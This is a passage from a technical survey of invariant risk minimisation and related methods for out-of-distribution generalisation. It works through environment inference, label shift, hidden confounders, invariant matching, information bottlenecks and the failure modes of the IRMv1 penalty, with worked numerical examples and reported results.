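EIIL matched IRM in the first case without any labels, but in the second it removed the feature it should have kept. Clustering methods also depend on an assumption. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes one such method, heterogeneous risk minimisation, which alternates between grouping the examples and learning an invariant predictor. According to Lin and colleagues, it relies on the unstable features differing more between the groups than the causal features do.

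### Side information that can replace the labels

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses additional information Z about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns a function of Z that divides the data into environments. Like EIIL, it chooses the division that makes the current predictor violate invariance the most, but the division can depend only on Z. Two conditions determine whether this works:

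1. Once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z provides further information about the target.
2. For every unstable feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the target.

With some technical assumptions, these conditions are enough for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features. Lin and colleagues also prove that each is necessary. If the first fails, ZIN can discard a feature it should keep. If the second fails, it keeps an unstable feature, just as IRM keeps a child that never changed in training.

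The first condition rules out using a direct cause or a direct effect of the target as Z. It also rules out assigning each example to an environment separately, since this can sort the examples by label. EIIL assigns examples this way, so it has no general guarantee. Choosing Z therefore requires some causal knowledge, though much less than a complete causal diagram.

Tests on real data show how much the choice of environments matters. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person in a photograph was smiling, using images in which smiling was correlated with gender. They gave ZIN other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender itself.

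Models trained on other continents were tested on classifying land cover in Africa from satellite data. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as side information and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Climate partly determines what grows in a place, so using it as side information violates the first condition.

In the third test, models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 predicted the prices of later houses, relative to others built in the same year. ZIN, which used the year of construction as Z, had a worst-case squared error of 0.48 on the later houses, compared with 0.67 for ERM. IRM had an error of 0.68 with the data divided by hand into ten-year environments, so an obvious division is not always useful.

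More recent methods search more aggressively for a difficult division of the data into environments. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, let an adversary adjust both the environments and the strength of the penalty. A stronger adversary can only make better use of variation already in the data.

### Choosing the next experiment

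Researchers who can run experiments can create the variation they need. Gamella and Heinze-Deml choose which variable to change next by checking which sets of variables are still invariant. Once an experiment changes a parent of the target, that parent belongs to every invariant set, whereas a changed child and its descendants belong to none.

Each round of active invariant causal prediction runs ICP on the data so far, selects a variable, changes it in an experiment and adds the results. A set that fails the test in one round cannot become invariant when environments are added, so later rounds need to test only the remaining sets. Each round tests at level α/T to keep the overall error rate at α over T rounds.

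The method tries to intervene on the target's parents and can combine three strategies to do so. The first considers only variables that seem to belong to the target's Markov blanket. The second permanently drops a variable if the empty set still passes the invariance test after an experiment on that variable, because the variable then cannot be a cause of the target. The third skips any variable that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets, since every direct or indirect cause appears in at least half of the invariant sets. The method also stops experimenting on variables that appear in all the accepted sets.

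In the running example, an experiment on X₁ is enough for ICP to return the correct parent. Predicting with the most informative invariant set also requires an experiment on X₂, because otherwise that set includes the child.

For IRM, one experiment on the child may not be enough. Suppose researchers keep X₁ and N at variance 10 and combine ordinary data, where X₂ ← Y + M, with an experiment that replaces X₂ with unrelated noise of variance 1. ICP rejects every set that contains X₂. Yet the best rule on the ordinary data, X₁/11 + 10X₂/11, passes the IRM test in both environments, because rescaling its output would not lower its risk in either. Its risks are 0.91 on the ordinary data and 19.1 in the experiment, so its average risk is 10, the same as the parent rule's. If researchers add a second experiment that replaces X₂ with noise of variance 4, only the parent rule and the zero rule still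 pass.

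## Hidden causes, changing class proportions and interventions on the target

The argument for predicting the target Y from its parents requires the mechanism of Y to be the same in every environment and the noise in Y to be independent of those parents. Many data sets violate at least one of these assumptions, and the remedy depends on which one.

### Changing class proportions

A disease may be rare in a screening clinic and common in a specialist hospital, yet cause the same symptoms in both. The graph is E → Y → X, where the environment E changes how common each class of Y is, but the mechanism that produces the symptom X from Y stays the same. Suppose X and Y are both 0 or 1, and X agrees with Y 75% of the time in every environment, whichever value Y takes.

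| Share of cases with Y = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The full definition of IRM requires these chances to match in both environments, which rules out predicting from the child. The best constant prediction is 0.5 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so the definition also rules out a constant, and no invariant predictor exists.

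In regression, the IRMv1 penalty can force the predictor to ignore a stable child of the target. Let X ← Y + M, where M has variance 1 and Y has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The best coefficient on X is 1/2 in the first environment and 4/5 in the second, so the penalty is zero in both only if the coefficient is zero. Predicting zero has risks of 1 and 4, whereas the ERM rule, 5X/7, has risks of 0.59 and 0.84.

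The binary example avoids this problem by coincidence. A rule that outputs log-odds of ln 3 when X = 1 and −ln 3 when X = 0 has no IRMv1 penalty in either environment, because rescaling its output would not lower the loss. Adding a constant would lower the loss in the second environment, but the penalty does not measure that. The rule is right 75% of the time in that environment, while always predicting 1 is right 80% of the time.

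The distribution of X given Y stays fixed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Y = 1 when X = 1 are the class odds multiplied by 0.75/0.25 = 3. This gives odds of 3 to 1 with balanced classes and 12 to 1 when 80% of cases are positive. Anyone who knows the new class proportions can therefore keep X, the child of Y, as a predictor and correct the prediction. If the proportions changed because a measured cause of Y changed, including that cause as a predictor also restores invariance.

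### Matching within classes, and the direction of causation

One way to keep such a child is to require each feature to have the same distribution across environments within each class. X meets this requirement because it equals 1 in 75% of positive cases and 25% of negative cases in every environment. It would fail unconditional matching, because the overall share of cases with X = 1 rises from 50% to 65%.

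Matching within classes is the wrong condition for a cause of Y. If we swap X and Y in the first example, then E → X → Y, and Y copies X 75% of the time. When the share of cases with X = 1 rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of Y given X stays the same, but the chance that X = 1 among positive cases rises from 75% to 92%.

Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, analyse linear models in which unlabelled inputs from the test environment are available. They show that unconditional matching works when all the inputs are effects of Y and the distribution of Y stays fixed. It does no better than ordinary training if that distribution shifts or if some inputs are causes. Their repair, conditional invariant residual matching, has three steps:

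1. Using the labelled environments, find a combination of inputs whose average given Y is the same in each. This serves as a stand-in for Y.
2. Subtract from every input the part that moves with the stand-in.
3. Fit a regression whose prediction has the same mean in training and test when applied to what remains of the inputs.

Suppose A and B both equal Y plus noise, and the environments also shift B. The first step selects A. Subtracting A from B cancels any change in the average of Y and leaves only the shift in B. If the test environment shifts B differently from the training environment used for the fit, the third step gives B no weight. Otherwise, the regression can use both A and B.

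*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) explains how causal direction determines the right penalty. The paper considers a labelled attribute Z that should not affect predictions, such as the sentiment of a product review when the target is whether readers find it helpful. As in the work on reward models, the aim is counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing only Z would not change the prediction. Each causal structure implies a necessary condition for this invariance that can be tested on data.

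| Direction | Source of the link between Z and Y | Predictions must be independent of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Y affects the text | Hidden common cause or selection | Within each class |
| The text affects Y | Hidden common cause | Overall |
| The text affects Y | Selection | Within each class |

Selection means that whether an example enters the data set depends on both Z and Y. The last row also requires that, once Z is known, the part of the text unaffected by Z is enough to predict Y.

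Let T be the part of the text that Z does not affect, and let U be a hidden common cause of Y and Z. When readers vote after reading, the graph is T → Y ← U → Z. T and Z are then independent overall but dependent within a class, because T and U both affect Y. When Y comes before the text, the graph is T ← Y ← U → Z, so T and Z are associated overall but independent given Y. For example, if the classes are balanced, T agrees with Y 75% of the time and Z agrees with Y 90% of the time, then T equals 1 in 70% of cases with Z = 1 and in 30% of the others, so an unconditional penalty would penalise the model for using T.

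Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon reviews with the language model BERT. In one test, where the target affects the text, they altered common words such as "the" to carry information about Z. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the within-class penalty, compared with 2.8% at best under the unconditional one. In another test, where the target was whether a product had a clothing tag and Z was the sentiment of the review, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. When the target was instead the helpfulness of the review, which the text affects, the unconditional penalty gave the more robust predictions.

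These tests support choosing the penalty to suit the causal direction, but each used balanced classes. The guarantee that Veitch and colleagues prove for new environments also assumes that class proportions stay fixed. When the proportions change, matching within classes can keep a stable feature, but the final prediction still needs the correction from Bayes' rule.

### When nobody has labelled the unwanted feature

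Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, drop the requirement to observe Z. In their graph, U affects both Y and Z, and the input contains separate effects of Y and Z. Only the distribution of U changes between environments. This excludes direct interventions on the effects of Y, so a predictor can safely use those effects. Because fewer kinds of change are possible, more predictors are invariant than under IRM's assumptions.

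Their method, ACTIR, learns a stable part g and an unstable part h of the prediction. In environment e, the prediction is

f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X),

where only the matrix M^e depends on the environment. The causal graph implies that g and h are independent given Y. ACTIR enforces a weaker condition, that they are uncorrelated after subtracting the average of h within each class. This is necessary for the right split but does not guarantee it.

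The unstable part can still be useful when a few labelled examples from the test environment are available. In a synthetic test, the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time, while the unstable one matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. IRM and ACTIR both scored about 75%. After ten labelled test examples, ACTIR rose to 89%, because h now indicated which label to avoid, while IRM stayed at 74%. On a version of the coloured digits, without labelled test examples, ACTIR scored 70.3% and IRM 60.0%. Jiang and Veitch chose the settings for that comparison using a validation environment where colour was already misleading, which made the task easier than choosing them from the training environments alone.

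ACTIR was also tested on photographs from four collections with unequal class proportions. It beat ordinary training by 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points on two collections and was slightly worse on the other two. This suggests that the method can still work under moderate changes in class proportions, though its theory does not fully cover them.

When the inputs include both causes and effects, IRM can also keep too few causes. Let Y ← A + B + noise, with A and B independent, and suppose that only the distribution of A changes during training. A alone is then an invariant set. If the average of B later rises by 5, predictions based on A are off by 5. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, try to collect all the causes in one representation, Φ, and put the effects in another, Ψ. Their objective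 combines four terms:

- the loss of a shared predictor that uses Φ;
- the loss of separate predictors for each environment, which use both Φ and Ψ;
- an IRM penalty on Φ;
- a penalty on dependence between Φ and Ψ within each class and environment.

The last term prevents the method from putting A in Φ and B in Ψ. Two causes of Y become dependent given Y, so they have to go together. In this model, effects are independent of the causes given Y, so the effects can go in Ψ. Salaudeen and Koyejo report in *Exploiting Causal Chains for Domain Generalization* that an earlier version of the method outperformed ERM and IRM when environmental factors influenced every feature but did not act directly on the target.

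Salaudeen and Koyejo's proof that Φ contains exactly the causes requires the environments to intervene on the effects. Without such interventions, all the conditions would still hold if Φ contained every input and Ψ contained none. They acknowledge a related failure, in which the effects alone give an invariant predictor and the two representations may swap roles. The method therefore still needs evidence that a child of the target is unstable.

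### Hidden common causes

Suppose an unmeasured variable H affects both Y and its parent X₁:

X₁ ← H + A

Y ← X₁ + H + N

H and N have variance 1, and A has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The graph contains the paths E → X₁ → Y and E → X₁ ← H → Y. Leaving X₁ out keeps the first path open, and including it opens the second, so no set of inputs is invariant, even though the equation for Y is the same in both environments.

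The reason is that X₁ carries information about H, and the amount depends on v, the variance of A. The best coefficient on X₁ is 1 + 1/(1 + v), which equals 1.5 in the first environment and 1.2 in the second, while the causal effect is 1 in both. The table includes a test environment in which v is 100.

| Rule | Risk when v = 1 | Risk when v = 4 | Risk when v = 100 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5X₁ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 26.3 |
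| 1.2X₁ | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| X₁ (causal effect) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always zero | 6 | 9 | 105 |

A strong IRMv1 penalty leaves only the zero rule, which is the worst in every column. V-REx selects the causal rule because that rule's error is H + N in every environment. The causal rule fails IRM's definition because it is not the best in either training environment. However, it is the only one of these rules whose risk does not grow with v.

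This advantage of V-REx depends on where the change occurs. If the environments change the variance of H instead, V-REx selects 2X₁, whose error no longer contains H. It then protects against changes in H but not against changes in A. Anchor regression and DRIG also allow hidden common causes, but they have the same limit.

Other fixes restrict the graph or the equations. Xiang's 2026 extension of the stable blanket discards inputs until no path connects the interventions to Y, which cannot help when every choice of inputs leaves a path open. Veitch and colleagues assume that the hidden cause adds to Y separately from the measured causes. They point out that if the two interact, the features may relate to Y differently in every environment, which makes it impossible to learn from other environments. For instance, if Y ← HX₁ and H is 1 in training but −1 at test, the correct prediction changes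 sign.

A hidden common cause can leave the relation between Y and its parents unchanged. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies the graph X₁ → Y ← H → X₂, where the hidden cause H affects X₂, which is not a parent of Y. The relation between Y and X₁ stays fixed because H is independent of X₁ and acts as part of the noise in Y. X₂ helps predict that noise, much as a child of Y would, and IRM can learn to drop X₂ if the environments differ enough to show that its relation to Y is unstable.

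### Changes in how the target responds to its causes

If the environments change the mechanism of Y itself, even a complete and unconfounded set of parents can stop predicting it correctly. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, show how a child of Y can reveal the change. Their example is

Y ← aX₁ + X₂ + N

X₃ ← Y + X₁ + M,

where X₁, X₂ and the noise terms N and M are independent with variance 1, and the coefficient a differs between environments. The graph has X₁, X₂ and E pointing to Y, and both Y and X₁ pointing to X₃.

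The best prediction of Y from all three inputs is

(a − 1)X₁/2 + X₂/2 + X₃/2.

A learner cannot use this directly in a new environment, where a is unknown. But regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂ requires no values of Y, and it gives (1 + a)X₁ + X₂. Call this prediction of the child P. The best prediction of Y is then

P/2 − X₁ + X₃/2,

with the same coefficients in every environment. Du and Xiang call this relation the invariant matching property.

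A learner estimates the fixed coefficients from labelled training data, then recalculates P from unlabelled inputs in the test environment. Two training environments are enough to identify the coefficients, provided the regression for the child differs between them. Suppose a is 1 in one training environment, 3 in the other and −2 in the test environment.

| Rule | Average training risk | Test risk |
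|---|---|---|
| Parents only: 2X₁ + X₂ | 2 | 17 |
| ERM: X₂/3 + 2X₃/3 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| Invariant matching | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The method needs the child here because, if Y had no children, the test inputs would contain no information about the new value of a. The theory also requires at least one child that is neither intervened on in any environment nor descended from an intervened child. If the test environment changed the coefficient of X₁ in the equation for X₃ from 1 to 3, the method would wrongly treat this as a change in a, and its risk would rise to 4.5.

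The formula above fails when the variance of N changes, because the best weight on the child changes too. A weaker version still holds, in which P − X₁ recovers the best prediction from the parents alone, with risk equal to the new variance of N. This version also holds if the noise variance of X₃ changes, but not if its coefficients or mean change.

In *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, Du and Xiang tested the approach on 500 random linear models with ten inputs. In the equation for Y, the changing part of the coefficients had a range five or ten times wider in the test environments than in training, depending on the experiment. The method had a lower median error than least squares, stabilized regression and anchor regression, even with only two training environments. Every model gave Y a child that remained unchanged, so the simulations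 tested estimation rather than the central assumption. Unlike IRM, the method needs inputs from the test environment before it can predict. The surgery estimator can also allow for changes in Y's mechanism, but it requires a causal diagram.

### When the invariant features already determine the label

Invariance can fail to remove an unstable feature even when no hidden cause interferes and the mechanism of Y stays fixed. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about Y once those features are known, and partially informative if the rest still adds some. The parent in the running example is only partially informative, because the child contains the noise in Y. In human-labelled photographs, the invariant features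 are usually closer to fully informative, since people label the animal without needing the background.

Take a binary feature X₁ that determines the label exactly, so Y = X₁, and a second feature X₂ that usually equals X₁, with a frequency that depends on the environment. The graph is Y ← X₁ → X₂ ← E, which makes X₂ a sibling of Y, not a child. Consider classifiers that predict 1 when

w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ ≥ (w₁ + w₂)/2.

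Every classifier with w₁ greater than |w₂| makes no training errors. If the risk is the error rate, all of them are also invariant, because no final rule can improve on zero errors. Adding any number of environments of the same kind does not help.

Relying on X₂ does no harm while X₂ is 0 or 1. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.9, the classifier is right for all four input combinations. But if X₂ is 5 in a test environment, the classifier predicts 1 even when X₁ = 0. The relevant condition is support overlap, which means that every feature value in the test environment also occurred somewhere in training, perhaps with a different frequency.

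Ahuja and colleagues prove three results for linear classification with fully informative features. They assume that the invariant features are bounded and that a gap separates the classes:

- If the invariant features may take new values at test, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error.
- If all combinations of invariant and unstable features at test also occurred in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even if they rely on the unstable features.
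- If only the unstable features may take new values, ERM and IRM both fail.

The first result holds because many boundaries can pass through the gap between two classes. These boundaries classify the training data identically but differ further away, and the data give no reason to prefer one. In linear regression, by contrast, the data can determine the slope, which then applies at any distance.

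### Preferring simpler representations

For the third case, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that contain less information about the input. They measure this by entropy. In the example, keeping both features costs more entropy than keeping X₁ alone, without reducing the error. Since entropy is hard to optimise, the practical objective penalises the variance of the output instead:

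Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² + γ Var(Φ) ].

The bottleneck penalty cannot replace the invariance penalty. Suppose the label depends on two binary causes and some noise, while a child of the label copies it with less noise. The child has lower entropy than the two causes together and predicts the label better in training, so the bottleneck penalty alone would select it even if its reliability changed between environments. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the two penalties works in the fully informative case if the invariant features have overlapping support, and in the partially informative case if there are enough varied environments.

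Their experiments support this only partly. The table shows results on small synthetic problems, with squared error in the first column and classification error in the other two.

| Method | Regression, partially informative, three environments | Classification, fully informative, three environments | Same classification, six environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.4 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| IRM | 11.2 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
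| ERM with bottleneck | 13.0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| IRM with bottleneck | 11.7 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Adding the bottleneck to ERM solved the classification problem. Adding it to IRM worked with three environments but failed almost completely with six. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the bottleneck with IRM when nobody knows which case applies, but these results show that the combination can lose the bottleneck's benefit in practice.

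*Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) instead penalises the entropy of the features given the label. The penalty is meant to remove features that look invariant in training but change later, as a child of the target can if no training environment intervened on it. The proof assumes that the truly invariant features vary less within each class than the others do. A child that tracks the label closely can violate this assumption, and the penalty would then favour the child.

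### How much data IRM needs compared with ordinary training

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares the two methods with finite data. Under covariate shift, where the average of Y given all the inputs never changes, both converge on the same correct predictor. For a finite list of K candidate predictors that includes the correct one, ERM comes within ν of the lowest risk with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

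(8L²/ν²) ln(2K/δ),

where L bounds the loss. IRM needs ln(4K/δ) in place of ln(2K/δ), plus enough data to estimate its penalty, a requirement that does not grow with K. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the change in the logarithm raises the number of examples by only 4%. IRM therefore offers no advantage under covariate shift, but its cost in data can be small.

When the inputs include an unstable child of Y, or an input that shares a hidden cause with Y, ERM can converge on the wrong predictor however much data it has. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within √ε of the right coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². By this bound, halving the distance takes up to 16 times as much data. The proof excludes predictors close to zero, which would otherwise satisfy the penalty. The number of environments it requires grows with the number of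 inputs n, or with n^p if the causes act through a polynomial of degree p.

They checked these predictions on four versions of the coloured digits, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. In the covariate-shift version, colour and label were correlated only because of how images were selected for the data set, and neither method was consistently better. IRM did better in the other three. It was least successful when a hidden variable, the random flip applied to the label, also influenced the colour. IRM's error there was 0.45 and ERM's was 0.7. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5, and reading the digit's shape perfectly would give 0.25.

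## Why the practical penalty can fail even with suitable environments

IRM cannot discard a child of the target if the training data contain no evidence against it. Its practical form, IRMv1, can fail even when they do. The penalty tests only whether rescaling the output would lower the loss, and some misleading rules pass this test. A flexible network can pass it near the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and a network that fits every training example passes automatically. The objective is also hard to optimise.

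### A misleading rule that passes the test

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces the coloured digits to two bits, both children of the target Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the digit's shape and is a copy of Y whose sign is flipped with probability α. X₂ represents the colour and is a copy of Y flipped with probability β. Only β differs between environments, so X₂ is an intervened child in training and at test.

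Let α be 0.1 in every environment, with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 in training and β = 0.9 at test. The table shows what three methods learn with unlimited data, along with their loss (half the squared error). "Relaxed IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of every output.

| Method | Output when X₁ = X₂ = 1 | Output when X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss |
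|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper prints 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but its own outputs give 0.30. Relaxed IRM depends on X₂ more than ERM does, and raising λ makes the dependence stronger. This harms the confidence of the predictions, but all three learned rules are equally accurate as classifiers because they have the same sign as X₁.

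To see where the misleading rule comes from, let u be the output when both bits are 1 and v the output when only X₁ is 1. Rescaling the output would not lower the loss if

(0.9 − 0.8β)u² + (0.1 + 0.8β)v² − (0.9 − β)u − (β − 0.1)v = 0.

For this to hold at two values of β, the coefficient of β must be zero. That coefficient is (v − u)(0.8(u + v) − 1), so either u = v or u + v = 1.25. If u = v, the rule ignores X₂, and their shared value is either 0 or 0.8. If u + v = 1.25, the solutions are u = 0.96 with v = 0.29, and u = 0.29 with v = 0.96.

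Full IRM rejects these last two rules because it checks each output value separately. At β = 0.2, the average of Y is 0.946 where the misleading rule outputs 0.956, and 0.385 where it outputs 0.294. The first output is slightly too high and the second is too low, and the errors cancel in the rescaling test. At β = 0.25, the averages are 0.929 and 0.5, and the errors cancel again.

### Why more environments may not help

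In the earlier linear examples, adding one environment usually eliminated a misleading rule. Here the condition is linear in β, so a rule that satisfies it at two values satisfies it at all of them. Four rules do, and extra environments can only change which of them has the lowest average risk. The misleading rule has the lowest until the average β passes about 0.29, so adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 would not change the result. Adding a single environment with β = 0.5 would raise the average to 0.32, and relaxed IRM would then select the right rule.

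The original coloured digits, the best-known demonstration of IRMv1, avoid the problem because their labels are noisy enough for the relaxation to work. They use α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 in training. The same algebra then requires u + v = 2 and u² − 2u + 1.5 = 0. The quadratic has no real solution, so only the zero rule and the shape rule remain. For other values of α, misleading rules of this form exist only if 8α(1 − α) ≤ 1, which means α below about 0.15 when shape is mostly reliable. Cross-entropy has a similar failure at α = 0.05 with the same values of β.

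Neural networks reproduce the failure only partly. In 100 runs with random settings, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original digits. With the flip rates in the table, the two performed about the same, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit model.

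Full IRM can also choose badly among rules that really are invariant. In an example from the same paper, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are each invariant across environments, but no rule that combines the two inputs is. The first rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second rule, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50 at test.

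### Two repairs for the relaxed test

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the flaw to the quantities the relaxation compares. For squared loss, full IRM requires the average of Y given the output to equal the output, which is the same condition in every environment. The relaxed test requires only that E[fY] = E[f²] in each environment, where f is the output. It does not require either side to stay constant across environments, and for the misleading rule both fall from 0.70 to 0.67.

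Their reciprocal principle reverses the condition and requires the average output given Y to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires E[fY] to be equal across environments. In the two-bit model, E[fY] is (0.9 − β)u + (β − 0.1)v, which is the same for two different values of β only if u = v. Among the rules that satisfy this, the one with the lowest risk is the correct one. The constraint is linear, so for squared loss and a linear model the problem is convex and training cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

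MRI-v1 can also work with fewer environments. In the earlier example where X₂ ← cY + M with c = 1 and c = 2, E[fY] is 10a + 20bc for the rule aX₁ + bX₂, so two environments are enough to force b = 0. IRMv1 and V-REx each needed three. Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear predictors in general, having more environments than unstable features is enough, provided the environments differ in sufficiently varied ways. They do not assume the normal noise or binary labels that Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed for IRM.

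The drawback is that the distributions of Y and of the stable features must not change. In the running example with s = 10 and s = 20, E[fY] is (a + 2b)s, so the constraint requires a = −2b. The best rule that satisfies it predicts zero, whereas IRMv1 finds the parent in the same example.

Huh and Baidya tested both methods on two versions of the coloured digits and on images of two overlaid wave patterns. In the wave images, the coarse pattern had a stable relation to the target, while the fine pattern's relation to it changed. They trained each method with an ordinary squared penalty and with the augmented Lagrangian method, which also keeps a running total of past violations, so the penalty weight does not have to grow without limit. The table gives the test risks, with squared error in the first column and cross-entropy in the others.

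| Method | Waves, regression | Waves, classification | Original coloured digits | Digits with 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| ERM with the unstable link removed | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

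A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.69. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to this zero rule. The augmented Lagrangian method prevented much of this failure, so part of it came from the training procedure rather than the relaxed test. MRI-v1 had lower risks, but on the original digits it was only slightly better than the zero rule. Its accuracy on both digit tasks was about one point below that of the better-trained IRMv1. These data sets keep the distribution of Y fixed, as MRI-v1 requires. On two collections of real photographs, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

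A second repair keeps the IRMv1 penalty and adds the V-REx penalty. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the two-bit model at α = 0.1, using β = 0.11 and β = 0.4 in training. Both the misleading rule and the correct rule have zero IRMv1 penalty, but the misleading rule has a lower average loss (0.17 against 0.18), so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the misleading rule at every value of λ. The V-REx penalty separates the two rules because the correct rule has a loss of 0.18 in both environments, while the misleading rule's losses are 0.12 and 0.22. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any α in the two-bit model, the two penalties together allow exactly the predictors that full IRM allows.

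Combining the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties also solves the example with c = 1 and c = 2, where each penalty alone selects a rule that uses the child. The combination fails in the running example, where the only linear rule with equal risks is X₂ alone. That rule fails the IRMv1 test, so no linear rule satisfies both penalties. Adding V-REx also requires its assumption that the noise in the target stays the same across environments.

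*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) instead attributes part of IRMv1's weakness to a lack of diversity in the training environments and extrapolates the penalty beyond them. In the two-bit model, the misleading rule's gradient is zero at every β, so extrapolating it to other values of β would not expose the rule.

### Shared optimality of the wrong quantity

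A similar problem arises if the quantity that must be optimal everywhere does not measure prediction. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies one such quantity, the coding rate of all the data minus the average coding rate within each class. The coding rate of a set of feature vectors measures how much space they fill, on a logarithmic scale, so the objective favours representations in which each class is compact and different classes point in different directions.

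In their example, C always equals the binary target Y, while S is a child of Y that disagrees with it with probability δ. The representation has two dimensions, with one direction for each value of the chosen feature. Using S alone gives a value below the optimum by

½ ln(1 + a²δ(1 − δ)/(1 + a)),

where a depends on the coding precision. With a = 4 and δ = 0.01, the value is 0.278, and the best possible value is 0.294. The formula is the same for δ and 1 − δ. If δ changes to 0.99 at test, the coding value stays at 0.278 while the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%.

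Zhou, Bi and colleagues then add a requirement modelled on IRM, that a single linear transformation of the features must maximise the coding objective in every training environment. The representation based on S satisfies this for any collection of δ values. A transformation is optimal if it keeps the two directions perpendicular, whichever class each direction represents.

This criticism applies to the coding objective, and IRM itself would handle the example. If δ were 0.01 in one environment and 0.02 in another, the probability of Y given S would change, so S alone would not be invariant. The result also concerns near-optimal representations, since every exact optimum allows perfect prediction at test when S is noisy. The paper does not establish whether gradient descent would settle on S. An experiment on Waterbirds suggests that the risk is real, because a network trained with the coding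 objective classified only 10.9% of waterbirds on land backgrounds correctly.

### Invariant near the training data only

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a different failure, which requires a non-linear representation. They use the same classification model as in their linear theorem, with invariant features z_c and environmental features z_e, but the input can now be any reversible mixture of the two. They construct a representation as follows:

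1. For each training environment and class, draw a ball around the mean of z_e, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
2. For inputs inside any of the balls, output only z_c.
3. For all other inputs, output both z_c and z_e.

The final rule uses the ERM coefficients everywhere. The result is the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

If each environmental feature has variance 1, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

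p = exp(−d_e min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where d_e is the number of environmental features and ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 features and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. Only these rare examples contribute to the gradient, so the IRMv1 penalty is at most proportional to p², apart from a factor that depends on the number of features and the size of their means. On the same examples the ERM predictor has a lower risk than the invariant one, so the objective may even favour the constructed predictor. Telling the two apart from data would take a number of samples exponential in d_e.

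If a test environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM on the data where IRM was supposed to do better. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks as the distance grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the argument to V-REx and similar penalties.

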